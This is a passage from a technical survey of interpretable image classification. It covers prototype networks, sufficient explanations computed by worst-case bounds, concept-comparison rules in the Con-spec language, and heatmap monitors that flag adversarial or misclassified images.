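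Training needs only class labels. It first pulls at least one patch of each image towards a prototype of the correct class and pushes all patches away from the prototypes of other classes. The linear rule stays fixed during this stage, with a weight of 1 from each prototype to its own class and −0.5 to every other class. Each prototype then moves to the nearest patch embedding from a training image of its class, so that it can be displayed as an actual image patch. Finally, training adjusts the linear rule's weights under a penalty that shrinks the negative ones towards zero.

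Moving the prototypes could change predictions, and Chen and colleagues prove a limit on this. Their theorem assumes that the prototypes move little compared with their distances from the image's patches, and that each prototype counts only towards its own class. With m prototypes per class, the correct logit then falls by at most

m log((1 + δ)(2 − δ))

and no other logit rises by more than that. The number δ, between 0 and 1, sets how much movement the theorem allows. For ten prototypes per class the limit is at least 6.9, so a correct prediction is safe only if its logit leads by about 14 or more.

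ProtoPNet classified cropped bird photographs with 76% to 80% accuracy, depending on the underlying network. Its accuracy was at most 3.5 percentage points below that of the same network without prototypes, and slightly higher for two of the six networks.

Prototypes have no names, so the user has to look at a rectangle cut from a training image and work out which feature the match is based on, which might be a shape, a colour or the background. The rectangle marks where the similarity was highest on the grid, but a deep network's patch embedding can also depend on pixels outside the rectangle.

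### TesNet and PIP-Net

In ProtoPNet, two prototypes of a class can represent the same thing. *Interpretable Image Recognition by Constructing Transparent Embedding Space* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) addresses this with TesNet, which replaces each prototype with a vector of length 1 and measures similarity as the dot product with a patch embedding. Training pushes the vectors within a class to be closer to perpendicular, so that each captures something different, and pushes the sets of vectors for different classes apart. As in ProtoPNet, TesNet takes the maximum similarity over patches for each prototype and combines these maxima with a linear rule.

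Another problem, which Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues (2023) point out in *PIP-Net*, is that ProtoPNet's training assumes that images of one class share the same parts. If a class consists of pictures with either a sun or a dog, a single prototype could come to represent both, because the training objective rewards the network for placing them close together.

PIP-Net therefore learns its prototypes before it learns the classes. It applies a softmax to each patch embedding, which turns the entries into non-negative numbers that add up to 1. Each entry gives the share of the patch that belongs to one prototype. This first stage trains the network to assign two altered versions of the same patch to the same prototype. The activation of a prototype is again its highest value over all patches, now between 0 and 1. The linear rule has no negative weights, and over 99% of its weights are zero.

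Nauta and colleagues tested whether the ten patches most similar to a prototype show the same part of the bird. On CUB test images, they did 93% of the time for PIP-Net and 46% of the time for ProtoPNet. Part of the difference comes from the underlying network, since PIP-Net reached 65% with a ResNet like the one in their ProtoPNet.

PIP-Net's weights are all positive or zero, so each logit is a sum of evidence for its class. If no relevant prototype is present, every logit is close to zero, and the model can abstain. On CUB, an average prediction involved ten prototypes with an activation above 0.1 and a non-zero weight for at least one class, and four of these had a non-zero weight for the predicted class.

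### The same top prototype with a different class

ProtoPNet explains a prediction by showing a fixed number of the most active prototypes. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) uses a small example to show how this can mislead. In the example, a model distinguishes emperor penguins from royal penguins with five prototypes. The names in the table are only for the reader's convenience.

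| Prototype | Activation | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Emperor's yellow neck patch | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Black back, white belly | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Royal beak | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Royal's yellow crests | 2 | 0 | 15 |

The emperor logit is 10 + 30 + 7 = 47 and the royal logit is 5 + 80 + 30 = 115, so the model predicts a royal penguin. If the model displays only the top prototype, its explanation is that the photograph shows a royal beak.

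Another photograph has the activations (6, 7, 1, 8, 2). The royal beak is still the top prototype, with the same activation of 8, so the explanation is the same. But the emperor logit is now 60 + 70 + 7 = 137, while the royal logit is still 115, so the model predicts an emperor penguin.

The royal beak did contribute 80 to the royal logit in both photographs, but the explanation is misleading because it implies that the beak was enough. The prediction also depended on the low activations of the emperor prototypes.

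### Sufficient explanations

A set of facts about an input is a sufficient explanation if every input that shares those facts gets the same class. Researchers in formal logic also call it an abductive explanation. The attribute rule from the toy example gives a simple case. It predicts truck if

(wheels + metallic) / √2 > ears

and each score lies between 0 and 1. Knowing that wheels is 0.9 does not settle the class. If metallic were 0 and ears were 1, the left side would be 0.64 and the right side 1. Knowing that wheels is 0.9 and ears is 0.2 does settle it, because the left side is at least 0.64 whatever the metallic score is.

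Wheels and metallic together are also sufficient, since the left side is then 1.06 and ears cannot exceed 1. Metallic and ears are sufficient too, so any two of the three scores guarantee the class, but no single score does. A prediction can thus have several minimal sufficient explanations, meaning explanations that would lose the guarantee if any fact were removed. A concept missing from one of them may still have been relevant to the prediction.

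Earlier work mostly applied this idea to pixels. An explanation was a set of pixels such that any image with the same values there would get the same class. Finding such sets usually takes expensive proof software, and the resulting scatter of pixels tells a person little. Soria and colleagues instead state the facts in terms of prototypes. In their abductive latent explanation (ALE), each fact gives the similarity between a prototype and a patch of the image, or the activation of a prototype. If E is the set of facts, f(v) the embedding of the image v, and c its predicted class, the requirement is

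for every image x: if f(x) satisfies the facts E about f(v), then the class of x is c

### Testing the worst case

Soria and colleagues check this requirement without trying out images. The facts in E imply a lower and an upper bound on every activation. Because the logits are linear in the activations, it is easy to find the values within these bounds that are worst for the prediction. For predicted class c and a competing class k, the procedure is as follows:

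1. Compare the two classes' weights for each prototype.
2. If the weight for k is at least as large as the weight for c, set the activation to its upper bound. Otherwise set it to its lower bound.
3. Compute both logits. If c is still at least level with k, then k cannot overtake it anywhere within the bounds.

If c passes this test against every other class, E is a sufficient explanation.

The top-k method is the simplest way to choose the facts. It lists the k most active prototypes with their activations, which implies that every other activation lies between 0 and the lowest one listed. The method starts with the most active prototype and adds the next most active, one at a time, until the test succeeds.

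For the penguin, the first candidate lists only the royal beak, with an activation of 8, so all other activations could be anything from 0 to 8. The competing class is emperor, so the worst case has the two emperor prototypes and the black back at 8 and the royal crests at 0. The second candidate adds the emperor neck patch, with an activation of 3, which lowers the upper bound for the remaining activations to 3.

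| Worst-case value | Royal beak listed | Royal beak and neck patch listed |
|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 8 | 3 |
| Emperor's yellow neck patch | 8 | 3 (listed) |
| Black back, white belly | 8 | 3 |
| Royal beak | 8 (listed) | 8 (listed) |
| Royal's yellow crests | 0 | 0 |
| Emperor logit | 216 | 81 |
| Royal logit | 120 | 95 |

The explanation needs two prototypes to guarantee the class. The photograph that the model classified as an emperor penguin no longer fits the explanation, because its neck patch has an activation of 7.

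The second item is a typical emperor feature, so the list includes evidence against "royal" as well as for it. The item belongs in the explanation because its similarity is an upper limit on the similarity of every prototype below it. If every prototype except the royal beak has a similarity of at most t, then in the worst case emperor scores 27t and royal scores 80 + 5t, so royal wins whenever t is below 3.6.

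The test is cautious because it considers all activations within the bounds, including combinations that no photograph could produce. An explanation that passes is certainly sufficient, but one that fails might still be sufficient for real images. The explanation sizes that Soria and colleagues report could therefore be larger than necessary.

### Tighter bounds from geometry

The top-k method treats the activations as unrelated numbers. But prototypes and patches are points in the same space, so a patch that is very close to one prototype must be far from another that lies elsewhere. The distances between prototypes are part of the trained model and known in advance. If z is a patch embedding and p and q are two prototypes, the triangle inequality gives

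|d(z, p) − d(p, q)| ≤ d(z, q) ≤ d(z, p) + d(p, q)

If a patch z is 1 away from prototype p, and prototype q is 5 away from p, then z is between 4 and 6 away from q. One measured distance therefore bounds the distances from that patch to all 2,000 prototypes. Similarity falls as distance grows, so these distance bounds also give bounds on the similarities. For each prototype, the highest lower bound and the highest upper bound over all patches then bound its activation.

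A second measured distance further restricts where the patch embedding can be. If the embedding is at distance 3 from prototype p and distance 4 from prototype q, it lies on a sphere around each. When p and q are 5 apart, these spheres meet in a circle (in more than three dimensions, a sphere of the same radius). The circle's radius is 2.4, the height of a 3-4-5 triangle above its longest side, and its centre lies on the line from p to q, 1.8 from p. Soria and colleagues enclose the circle in a ball of radius 2.4 and use the ball to bound the embedding's distance to any other prototype. Each further measured distance shrinks the ball or leaves it the same size.

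Whether the ball or the triangle inequality gives the narrower range depends on where the third prototype lies. If it is 10 away from the centre of the ball, the ball puts its distance from the patch between 7.6 and 12.4. The triangle inequality gives a wider range, from 7.2 to 13.2, if the line from the centre to the prototype is at a right angle to the line through p and q. If the prototype instead lies on the line through p and q, on the far side of p, the triangle inequality narrows the range to between 9.2 and 11.2. The ball loses information because it contains many points that are not on the circle.

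An explanation of this kind is a list of patch-prototype pairs. The algorithm adds the closest pairs until the worst-case test succeeds. It then goes back through the list and drops every pair that isn't needed for the test to succeed.

### How many similarities real models need

Soria and colleagues trained a ProtoPNet on each of seven datasets, with ten prototypes per class, and computed explanations for test images. The table gives the average number of prototypes that the top-k method had to list.

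| Dataset | Prototypes in the model | All predictions | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100 | 8.8 | 8.8 | none sampled |
| Stanford Cars | 1,960 | 24.9 | 12.3 | 140.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 41.4 | 36.9 | 61.9 |
| Oxford Pets | 370 | 77.7 | 67.9 | 122.8 |
| CUB | 2,000 | 239.3 | 217.0 | 352.0 |
| Oxford Flowers | 1,020 | 287.7 | 193.6 | 525.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,000 | 896.6 | 867.6 | 940.8 |

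An average prediction on CUB needs 239 of the 2,000 prototypes, but a typical display shows ten or fewer. On CIFAR-100, the explanation covers nine tenths of the model.

Soria and colleagues conclude from the averages above ten that nearly all of the original ten-prototype explanations are misleading. The averages alone do not establish this, because the mean for correctly classified cars is only 12.3, and many individual images may need fewer than ten. The cautious test may also reject some explanations that would hold for every real photograph. The conclusion is plausible for birds and flowers, where the averages are far above ten.

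In all six datasets where the model made errors, wrong predictions needed longer explanations than correct ones. This is probably because the predicted class often leads by only a small margin when the model is wrong, so the bounds have to be tighter to rule out every other class. Soria and colleagues suggest using explanation length as a sign of uncertainty, but the margin is much easier to compute and may provide much of the same information.

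The geometric bounds helped most on CIFAR-10, where the whole image is a single patch. The triangle inequality reduced the average explanation from 41.4 prototypes to 8.7 pairs, while the ball method needed 20.2. On CUB, with 49 patches per image, the triangle method needed 671 pairs for correct predictions. For wrong predictions it needed all 98,000 possible pairs, so the explanation consisted of everything the model had computed.

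The 671 pairs and 217 prototypes are hard to compare directly, because a statement about a prototype's activation also limits how similar each of the 49 patches can be to that prototype. Soria and colleagues therefore multiply the top-k sizes by 49, which gives 10,632 for correct predictions on CUB and makes the triangle method look far more compact. A person reading the explanation would still have to read 217 statements for top-k and 671 for the triangle method.

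### Cosine, softmax and Gaussian similarities

The geometric bounds assume ordinary distances, which many newer prototype models do not use. *Beyond L2* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, August 2026) extends the method to several of these models. The top-k method works unchanged because it uses only the order of the activations and their lowest possible value, but the geometric bounds need a new derivation for each type of similarity.

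For cosine similarity, the obvious distance would be 1 minus the cosine, but this violates the triangle inequality. Take three vectors at 0°, 45° and 90°. Each step of 45° has a distance of 0.29, yet the distance from the first vector to the last is 1, more than the two steps together. The angles themselves do obey the inequality. If a patch has cosine a with a prototype, and that prototype has cosine b with another, the patch's cosine with the other prototype lies within

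ab ± √(1 − a²) √(1 − b²)

With a = 0.8 and b = 0.6, the range is 0.48 ± 0.48, or 0 to 0.96. Two or more known angles confine the patch to a cap on the surface of a sphere, which plays the same role as the ball. Soria and colleagues scale all patch embeddings to length 1 for this purpose, whereas the original TesNet takes the dot product with embeddings of any length.

In PIP-Net, a softmax makes a patch's similarities to all the prototypes add up to 1. If a patch's similarity to one prototype is 0.9, its similarities to the others total 0.1, so none of them can exceed 0.1.

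PIP-Net's sparse weights allow another shortcut. The explanation starts with all prototypes that have a non-zero weight for the predicted class, which determines that class's logit exactly. Suppose truck has two such prototypes, with activations of 1.0 and 0.9 and weights of 2 and 1, so its logit is 2.9. Cat also has two, ears and whiskers, each with a weight of 2. Since no activation exceeds 1, the cat logit could be as high as 4. If the explanation also includes ears, with an activation of 0.1, the cat logit can be at most 0.2 + 2 = 2.2, so truck is certain whatever the activation of whiskers.

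Gaussian models give each prototype a width, so the same distance counts as closer for a wide prototype than for a narrow one. If a prototype's width is the same in all directions, one can convert each similarity into an ordinary distance, apply the ball method, and convert the resulting bounds back into similarities. Soria and colleagues also cover ProtoPool, which subtracts a prototype's average similarity over all patches from its highest one.

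They trained these models on three datasets. The table gives the average number of prototypes under the top-k method.

| Model | Flowers | Pets | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 199 | 99 | 314 |
| Gaussian ProtoPNet | 257 | 63 | 95 |
| ProtoPool | – | – | 67 |
| TesNet | 295 | about 16 | 58 |
| PIP-Net | 135 | 131 | 18 |

On CUB, PIP-Net needed a mean of 18 prototypes to settle a prediction, while ProtoPNet needed 314. The standard deviation for PIP-Net was 38, about twice the mean, so most images probably needed fewer than 18 prototypes and a few needed many more. PIP-Net's accuracy was 82.7%, compared with 83.9% for ProtoPNet. The sparse-weight method shortened PIP-Net's explanations to 103 prototypes on flowers and 30 on pets. On CUB, the sparse-weight method did worse than the top-k method, listing 28% of the prototypes instead of 2.3%.

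TesNet may have smaller explanations than PIP-Net on pets, although Soria and colleagues say that PIP-Net's are the smallest on every dataset. TesNet needed only 4.4% of its prototypes there, which is about 16 if it has ten per class, as on the other two datasets, compared with PIP-Net's 30. Explanation sizes also vary between models of the same type. The 2025 and 2026 ProtoPNets both classify about 84% of CUB images correctly, but the first needs 239 prototypes on average and the second 314.

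The geometric methods were often too slow. For TesNet and the Gaussian model, they exceeded the time limit on CUB. For ProtoPNet, the ball method took about 41 minutes per bird on average, compared with one second for the top-k method, and still listed 1,349 pairs.

### What a long explanation is worth

Few people would read 239 similarities to learn why a model predicted a woodpecker. Nauta and colleagues say that ProtoPNet's 2,000 prototypes "can be overwhelming for a user", and Soria and colleagues concede that their own explanations are arguably too large for people to interpret. Soria and colleagues regard this size as a finding about the networks. If guaranteeing a prediction takes hundreds of prototypes, the prediction is more complex than a display of a few matching parts suggests.

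That argument is sound about ProtoPNet's displays, but a long sufficient explanation is not a good substitute for them, because the facts in it are exact values. Read literally, the two-item penguin explanation covers only photographs in which the royal beak has an activation of exactly 8 and the neck patch has an activation of exactly 3. An explanation with hundreds of exact values would cover hardly any photograph other than the original, so a guarantee about all similar inputs would be nearly empty.

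Sometimes an explanation can use ranges of activations instead of exact values. A higher activation for the royal beak only raises the royal logit, so "at least 8" works as well as "exactly 8". The neck patch's activation can be anywhere between 0 and 3. The explanation is then that the royal beak's activation is at least 8 and all others are at most 3, which covers many photographs and is easier to remember. Finding such ranges is harder with 200 classes, because the same prototype may favour the predicted class over one competitor but favour another competitor over the predicted class.

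A narrower question can also shorten the list. The worst-case test treats each competing class separately, and a full explanation has to rule out all 199 other species. Explaining only why the model chose one woodpecker over a similar one requires just the facts that rule out that competitor. This never takes more facts than ruling out every competitor, and it may take far fewer. Soria and colleagues name such contrastive explanations as a next step.

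Another option is to change the model. The results for PIP-Net suggest that sparse, non-negative weights help, and removing redundant prototypes after training would shorten the lists for every model. Soria and colleagues prefer to compare models by relative size, the share of all possible facts that an explanation uses, because the number of prototypes and patches differs between models. This is reasonable for comparing architectures, but the absolute number matters more to a reader. For example, PIP-Net's softmax method used 250 pairs on flowers, even though this was only 0.2% of the possible pairs.

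Even a short list of prototypes helps only if users can tell what each one represents. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025), which builds on PIP-Net, reports that users often find prototypes in PIP-Net's explanations that lack conceptual clarity. Like the property checks on logical rules, the worst-case test cannot detect this problem, because it does not use the pictures.

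## Rules that compare one concept with another

Some rules depend only on which of two concepts scores higher. In a photograph of a truck, for example, wheels should score higher than ears. Mangal and colleagues call such a statement a strength predicate and write it as wheels > ears. A developer can combine these comparisons into rules for how a classifier should behave, then check whether it follows them. The classifier does not need a concept layer. Mangal and colleagues examined the ResNet18 whose embeddings they had mapped into CLIP's space.

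### The geometry of a comparison

Let a be the direction for wheels, b the direction for ears, and z the embedding of an image. The predicate wheels > ears holds if

cos(z, a) > cos(z, b)

Both cosines divide by the length of z. Multiplying both sides by this length removes it and leaves

z · (a/‖a‖ − b/‖b‖) > 0

The left side is a weighted sum of the entries of z, so the embeddings that satisfy the predicate fill a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. The margin between two classes under a linear rule has the same form.

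Suppose that a = (1, 0) and b = (0.6, 0.8), which both have length 1. The predicate becomes z₁ > 0.6z₁ + 0.8z₂, or

0.4z₁ − 0.8z₂ > 0

Wheels are therefore stronger whenever z₁ is more than twice z₂. The embedding (3, 1) gives 0.4 and satisfies the predicate, while (1, 1) gives −0.4 and does not. The wheels and ears directions are 53° apart, and the boundary runs halfway between them, about 27° from each. Doubling an embedding doubles the sum without changing its sign.

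A rule that compares an embedding's cosines with two concepts has a flat boundary, whereas a threshold on a single cosine accepts a cone, whose surface is curved in more than two dimensions. Flat boundaries are much easier for a solver to handle when it has to prove that a rule holds for a whole region of embeddings.

For a network other than CLIP, the mapped embedding Mz + d takes the place of z. With u = a/‖a‖ − b/‖b‖, the predicate is then

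(Mᵀu) · z + u · d > 0

This is still a half-space, but its boundary need not pass through the origin, so doubling z can now change the result.

### What a comparison avoids and what it loses

A yes-or-no rule for a single concept needs a threshold, and the best threshold differs between concepts. *CLIPping the Limits* (2024) sorted driving images by their cosine distance from prompts such as "snow". The best thresholds for four prompts ranged from 0.740 to 0.779, so a distance of 0.76 could count as a match for one prompt and a mismatch for another. Finding the best threshold requires labelled images, although an estimate from the distribution of distances came within 0.017 of it.

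A comparison needs no threshold. Suppose fog halves the scores in the toy example from (0.9, 0.6, 0.2) to (0.45, 0.3, 0.1). A threshold of 0.5 would no longer detect wheels, but the rule wheels > ears would still hold.

A comparison between two concepts cannot express that both are absent. A photograph of a lake with the scores (0.03, 0.02, 0.01) satisfies the same comparisons as the truck. In the two-dimensional example, the embedding (−1, −3) points away from both concepts, with a cosine of −0.32 with wheels and −0.95 with ears, yet it satisfies wheels > ears.

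A comparison also cannot express that both concepts are present, because it only states which one scores higher. This matters for CLIP, which tends to respond to the most prominent object in a picture. *Adapting Vision-Language Models from Iconic to Inclusive for Multi-Label Recognition Without Labels* (2026) found that CLIP recognized about one object per image in the MS-COCO collection, where the average image contains 2.9. If a dog is looking out of a truck's window, whether wheels > ears holds may depend on whether the truck or the dog is more prominent.

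The same score may also indicate different strengths for different concepts. *When Text and Images Don't Mix* (2024) reports that CLIP's text embeddings cluster together, which biases its similarity scores and causes prediction errors. Suppose the captions for "tail" gave a cosine 0.05 higher than those for "metallic" on every picture. The predicate metallic > tail would then fail even for metal objects without tails.

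Requiring the difference between the two cosines to exceed some value t could correct for this, but it reintroduces thresholds, one for each pair of concepts. The condition also becomes u · z > t‖z‖, so the length of z no longer cancels and the boundary is generally curved. Subtracting the average image embedding from z before the comparison removes much of a constant offset and keeps the boundary flat, but it does not help if one concept's scores vary more widely than the other's.

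### Relative attributes

An earlier form of the idea compares the same concept in two images, which avoids the problem of different scales. Parikh and Grauman argued in *Relative Attributes* (2011) that many properties are a matter of degree. People may disagree about whether a man with a faint smile is smiling, but they can usually agree that he is smiling more than someone else.

For each attribute, Parikh and Grauman learn a direction w from pairs of images whose order is known. If image i shows more of the attribute than image j, the training objective favours

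w · xᵢ > w · xⱼ

where xᵢ and xⱼ are the images' feature vectors. This comparison uses one direction and two images, whereas a strength predicate uses two directions and one image.

In tests on photographs of outdoor scenes and of eight well-known people, the learned directions ordered 89% of the scene pairs and 82% of the face pairs correctly. The scores of ordinary yes-or-no classifiers were less accurate, at 80% and 67%, because these classifiers are trained to separate two groups but not to order the images within each group.

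Comparisons can also describe a class without any photographs of it. Given that bears are furrier than giraffes but less furry than rabbits, the method places the average furriness of bears halfway between the other two. In another experiment, people picked which of three images fitted an automatic description. Their first choice was right 48% of the time with relative descriptions. With yes-or-no descriptions it was right 34% of the time, hardly better than guessing.

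Modern embeddings often already contain such directions. In *On the rankability of visual embeddings*, Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2025) tested seven image encoders on properties such as age and crowd size. In many of the embeddings, images could be ordered by a property along a straight line, and two extreme examples were often enough to find that line.

### The Con-spec language

Engineers usually verify software against a formal specification, a precise statement of what it must do. Such statements are hard to write for image classifiers because the inputs are pixels and the embeddings have no names. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) still calls specifications over learned representations an open challenge. Mangal and colleagues designed the language Con-spec for this purpose. It has few elements:

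| Expression | When it is true |
|---|---|
| A > B | the image scores higher for concept A than for concept B |
| predict(c) | class c alone has the highest logit |
| not, and, or | as in ordinary logic |
| hasCon(A) | A scores higher than every other concept on a list |

The last expression is short for several comparisons joined by "and". Likewise, the implication "if E then F" is short for "not E, or F".

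Whether a rule holds depends on the classifier, on the function that scores the concepts, and on the rule's scope, which is the set of inputs it covers. The scope can be every possible input, a region, or a collection of test images. The scoring function can be anything that returns a number for each concept, including another neural network. The same rule can therefore hold under one scoring function and fail under another for the same classifier.

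The definition of hasCon needs some care. One of the rules Mangal and colleagues give as an example is

hasCon(metallic) and hasCon(wheels) and not hasCon(ears) ⇒ predict(truck) or predict(car)

Mangal and colleagues usually compare the relevant concepts only with concepts that are irrelevant to the image. For a truck, metallic and wheels have to rank above concepts such as ears and wings, but not above each other. If each concept had to rank above all the others, metallic would have to rank above wheels and wheels above metallic. That condition could never be true, so the rule would hold for any classifier.

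hasCon(ears) requires ears to score higher than every other concept on its list, so a single higher-scoring concept makes "not hasCon(ears)" true, even if the ears score is high. For example, if wings were on the list, an image with an ears score of 0.80 and a wings score of 0.81 would count as having no ears.

### From concepts to class and from class to concepts

Con-spec rules can run in either direction. A rule from concepts to class, such as "if wheels > ears, then truck", gives a sufficient condition for the class. A rule from class to concepts, such as "if truck, then wheels > ears", gives a necessary condition. Different mistakes violate them:

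| | Model predicts truck | Model predicts another class |
|---|---|---|
| Wheels > ears | both rules hold | "if wheels > ears, then truck" fails |
| Ears at least as strong as wheels | "if truck, then wheels > ears" fails | both rules hold |

A correctly classified car violates the first rule, which is why the example from Mangal and colleagues allows truck or car. If the only condition in that version is wheels > ears, a correctly classified ship can still violate it. A ship has neither wheels nor ears, but one of the two concepts must score higher, and it may be wheels. Rules from concepts to class therefore need enough comparisons to exclude images that lack the concepts.

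Mangal and colleagues concentrate on rules from class to concepts, which they regard as formal explanations. They say that if the model predicts truck only when wheels > ears, it does so for the "right" reasons. This claim is too strong, because the rule only establishes that the prediction and the comparison occur together. A model that recognized trucks by the road beneath them would satisfy the rule as long as its embeddings happened to score higher for wheels than for ears.

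In *Attack logics, not outputs*, Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025) propose searching for violations of both types of rule. They start with an image that obeys a rule, such as "if red and octagonal, then stop sign", and look for a tiny change to the pixels that breaks it. An ordinary attack on a classifier succeeds as soon as the class changes, but this one succeeds only if the network still detects red and an octagon while no longer predicting a stop sign. For the rule "if not octagonal, then not a stop sign", the attack can succeed without changing the class, by making the network stop detecting the octagon. They prove that adding a concept condition never enlarges the set of outputs that count as a successful attack on a class. They expect the resulting images to be useful for retraining but have not yet tested this.

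Their concept scores come from linear classifiers attached to the network's own layers, which need labelled examples, as concept activation vectors do. They object that the CLIP scores of Mangal and colleagues depend on ambiguous words and are imprecise for terms whose referents look alike, such as "circle" and "octagon". They also note that simple visual concepts may be easier to find in earlier layers than in the single late layer that Mangal and colleagues map to CLIP.

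### Which comparisons to expect on RIVAL10

Checking whether CLIP's comparisons agree with common sense requires a list of comparisons that ought to hold. Mangal and colleagues derived theirs from RIVAL10, a dataset of about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes. Each photograph is labelled for 18 attributes, with an outline showing where each attribute that is present appears. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues built the dataset to study which parts of an image a classifier relies on, and described it in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (2022).

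The labels came from workers on Mechanical Turk, although *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* attributes them to domain experts. Workers first had to pass a test on 20 images. On control images with known answers, their labels had a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 0.84. Later work on the outlines removed some of the false positives. The attributes are informative, since a linear classifier given only the 18 labels identified the class of 93.3% of test images.

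Mangal and colleagues call a concept relevant to a class if more than 70% of the class's training images have it, and irrelevant otherwise. They then expect every relevant concept to beat every irrelevant one. A class with r relevant concepts therefore has r × (18 − r) expected comparisons:

| Class | Relevant concepts | Expected comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Truck | wheels, text, metallic, rectangular, long, tall | 6 × 12 = 72 |
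| Ship | metallic, rectangular, wet, long, tall | 5 × 13 = 65 |
| Equine | long snout, ears, tail, mane, hairy | 5 × 13 = 65 |
| Plane | wings, metallic, long, tall | 4 × 14 = 56 |
| Dog | long snout, floppy ears, ears, hairy | 4 × 14 = 56 |
| Deer | long snout, horns, ears, hairy | 4 × 14 = 56 |
| Car | wheels, metallic, rectangular | 3 × 15 = 45 |
| Cat | ears, coloured eyes, hairy | 3 × 15 = 45 |
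| Bird | wings, beak, patterned | 3 × 15 = 45 |
| Frog | wet | 1 × 17 = 17 |

The total is 522. Many comparisons occur in more than one class, such as wheels > wings for both trucks and cars.

The 70% threshold makes some of these expected comparisons questionable for individual photographs. Cats have tails, but "tail" is not on their list of relevant concepts, presumably because too few of the pictures show one. The expected comparison is therefore ears > tail, even for a cat seen from behind. A relevant concept can also be missing from up to 30% of a class's images. Even ideal concept scores would therefore fail some of these comparisons, contrary to Mangal and colleagues' assumption that ideal scores would satisfy all sensible comparisons every time.

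### How often the comparisons held

Mangal and colleagues measured how often each comparison held on the test images of its class, first with CLIP's embeddings and then with the ResNet18's mapped embeddings. For trucks, the rates were consistently high in both cases, except for comparisons involving "text". Results were similar for cars and the other classes. The researchers conclude that CLIP represents most of the concepts well and that the map preserves them.

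The proofs used only comparisons that held on more than 95% of the training images. In the experiments on CLIP, this left 37 of the 72 comparisons for trucks and 32 of the 45 for cars. Text accounts for at most 12 of the 35 excluded truck comparisons, so at least 23 others also missed this threshold.

The case study used the same two models and reports results for the 474 truck images that the ResNet classified correctly. Most of the expected comparisons held often, but metallic > tail and several comparisons with text, including text > tail and text > horns, did not. The comparison tail > beak often held, although trucks have neither. The researchers suggest that other concepts in the images may be responsible, but one of the two concepts must rank higher even when both are absent.

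These rates are averages over whole classes and do not establish grounding, because a wheels score that recognized trucks rather than wheels would achieve equally good rates.

### Locating a fault

The case study also used comparisons to find out why the ResNet made mistakes. A wrong prediction can come from the encoder, if the embedding misrepresents the image, or from the head, the final layer that turns the embedding into a class. The researchers separate the two as follows:

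1. They take an image that the ResNet misclassified and CLIP classified correctly.
2. They map the ResNet's embedding into CLIP's space and let CLIP's classifier choose a class.
3. If the result is now correct, the embedding probably contained the necessary information, and they count the mistake as a head error. Otherwise they count it as an encoder error.

The ResNet misclassified 163 test images, of which CLIP classified 145 correctly. The procedure attributed 61 of these 145 mistakes to the encoder and 84 to the head. An inaccurate map can also turn a correct embedding into a wrong class, so the encoder may not have caused all 61.

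To test the procedure, the researchers damaged the network on purpose by randomizing a few weights.

| Damaged part | Encoder errors | Head errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61 | 84 |
| All convolutional layers of the encoder | 4,271 | 405 |
| Head | 101 | 4,571 |
| One block of the encoder | 1,183 | 3,064 |

It usually identified the damaged part when the damage affected the whole encoder or the head. But when the damage affected only one block of the encoder, it attributed 72% of the mistakes to the head. The split of 61 to 84 for the undamaged network is therefore only a rough guide.

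A semantic heatmap shows which concepts were involved. It is a grid of 18 × 18 cells, one for each comparison. For a single image, a cell is 1 if the comparison holds and 0 if it doesn't. This grid contains no more information than a ranking of the 18 concepts by strength, since the ranking determines every comparison. For a set of images, each cell gives the share of images for which the comparison holds. Subtracting one set's heatmap from another's shows where the two sets differ.

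Among the trucks, the procedure found 8 encoder errors and 14 head errors. The heatmap for the encoder errors differed from that of correctly classified trucks by 0.115 per cell on average, and the heatmap for the head errors by 0.077. This fits how the procedure sorted the errors, because the heatmaps depend only on the encoder's output. For the encoder errors, ten of the expected comparisons differed by 0.25 to 0.45, and eight of these involved wheels or text. The researchers infer that the model has trouble with these two concepts. But each of the eight photographs changes a cell by 0.125, so two or three could account for many of these differences.

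### Monitoring a classifier at run time

Heatmaps can also serve as a warning system while a classifier is in use. The case study tested this mainly on adversarial images, which contain tiny changes designed to cause a wrong prediction. One method of making them, projected gradient descent (PGD), was allowed to change each pixel value by at most 8/255 of its range. It reduced the ResNet's accuracy from 96.7% to zero, and the procedure attributed 93% of the resulting mistakes to the encoder. A few comparisons on trucks, such as rectangular > horns and long > ears, held about as often as before, but most of the expected ones did not.

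For each class, the monitor stores one heatmap for normal images and one for attacked images that the ResNet assigned to that class. It sets each cell to 1 if its comparison held for at least 60% of the images and to 0 otherwise. When a new image arrives, the monitor computes its heatmap and measures the overlap with each stored one, dividing the number of comparisons true in both by the number true in at least one. For example, if 153 comparisons are true in the image's heatmap, 140 are true in the stored one, and 120 are true in both, the overlap is 120/173 = 0.69. The monitor raises an alarm if the image's heatmap overlaps more with the attacked heatmap than with the normal one.

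The researchers built the heatmaps from 75% of the test images and tested the monitor on the rest. They used the same method for ordinary misclassifications, with heatmaps of correct and incorrect predictions.

| Type of problem | Problem images flagged | Normal images passed |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM attack | 74.0% | 94.3% |
| FAB attack | 68.3% | 95.0% |
| PGD attack, limit per pixel | 67.8% | 79.2% |
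| Mixture of attacks | 63.1% | 84.7% |
| PGD attack, limit on the total change | 9.7% | 91.7% |
| Ordinary misclassification | 16.3% | 95.1% |

The low rate for the PGD attack with a limit on the total change matters little because that limit allows much smaller changes, and the ResNet still classified 96.3% of the attacked images correctly. The other attacks targeted only the classifier, so an attacker who knew about the monitor might find changes that also keep the comparisons normal.

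The paper's introduction gives a detection accuracy of about 80% for both attacks and misclassifications. This fairly describes the first four rows if the two columns are averaged, but the average for misclassifications alone is 56%. The paper reports that the monitor detected between 50% and 100% of misclassifications in individual classes. An overall rate of 16.3% cannot be an average of these figures, so it was presumably calculated differently. The class figures are unreliable because the test included only about 40 misclassified images, or four per class.

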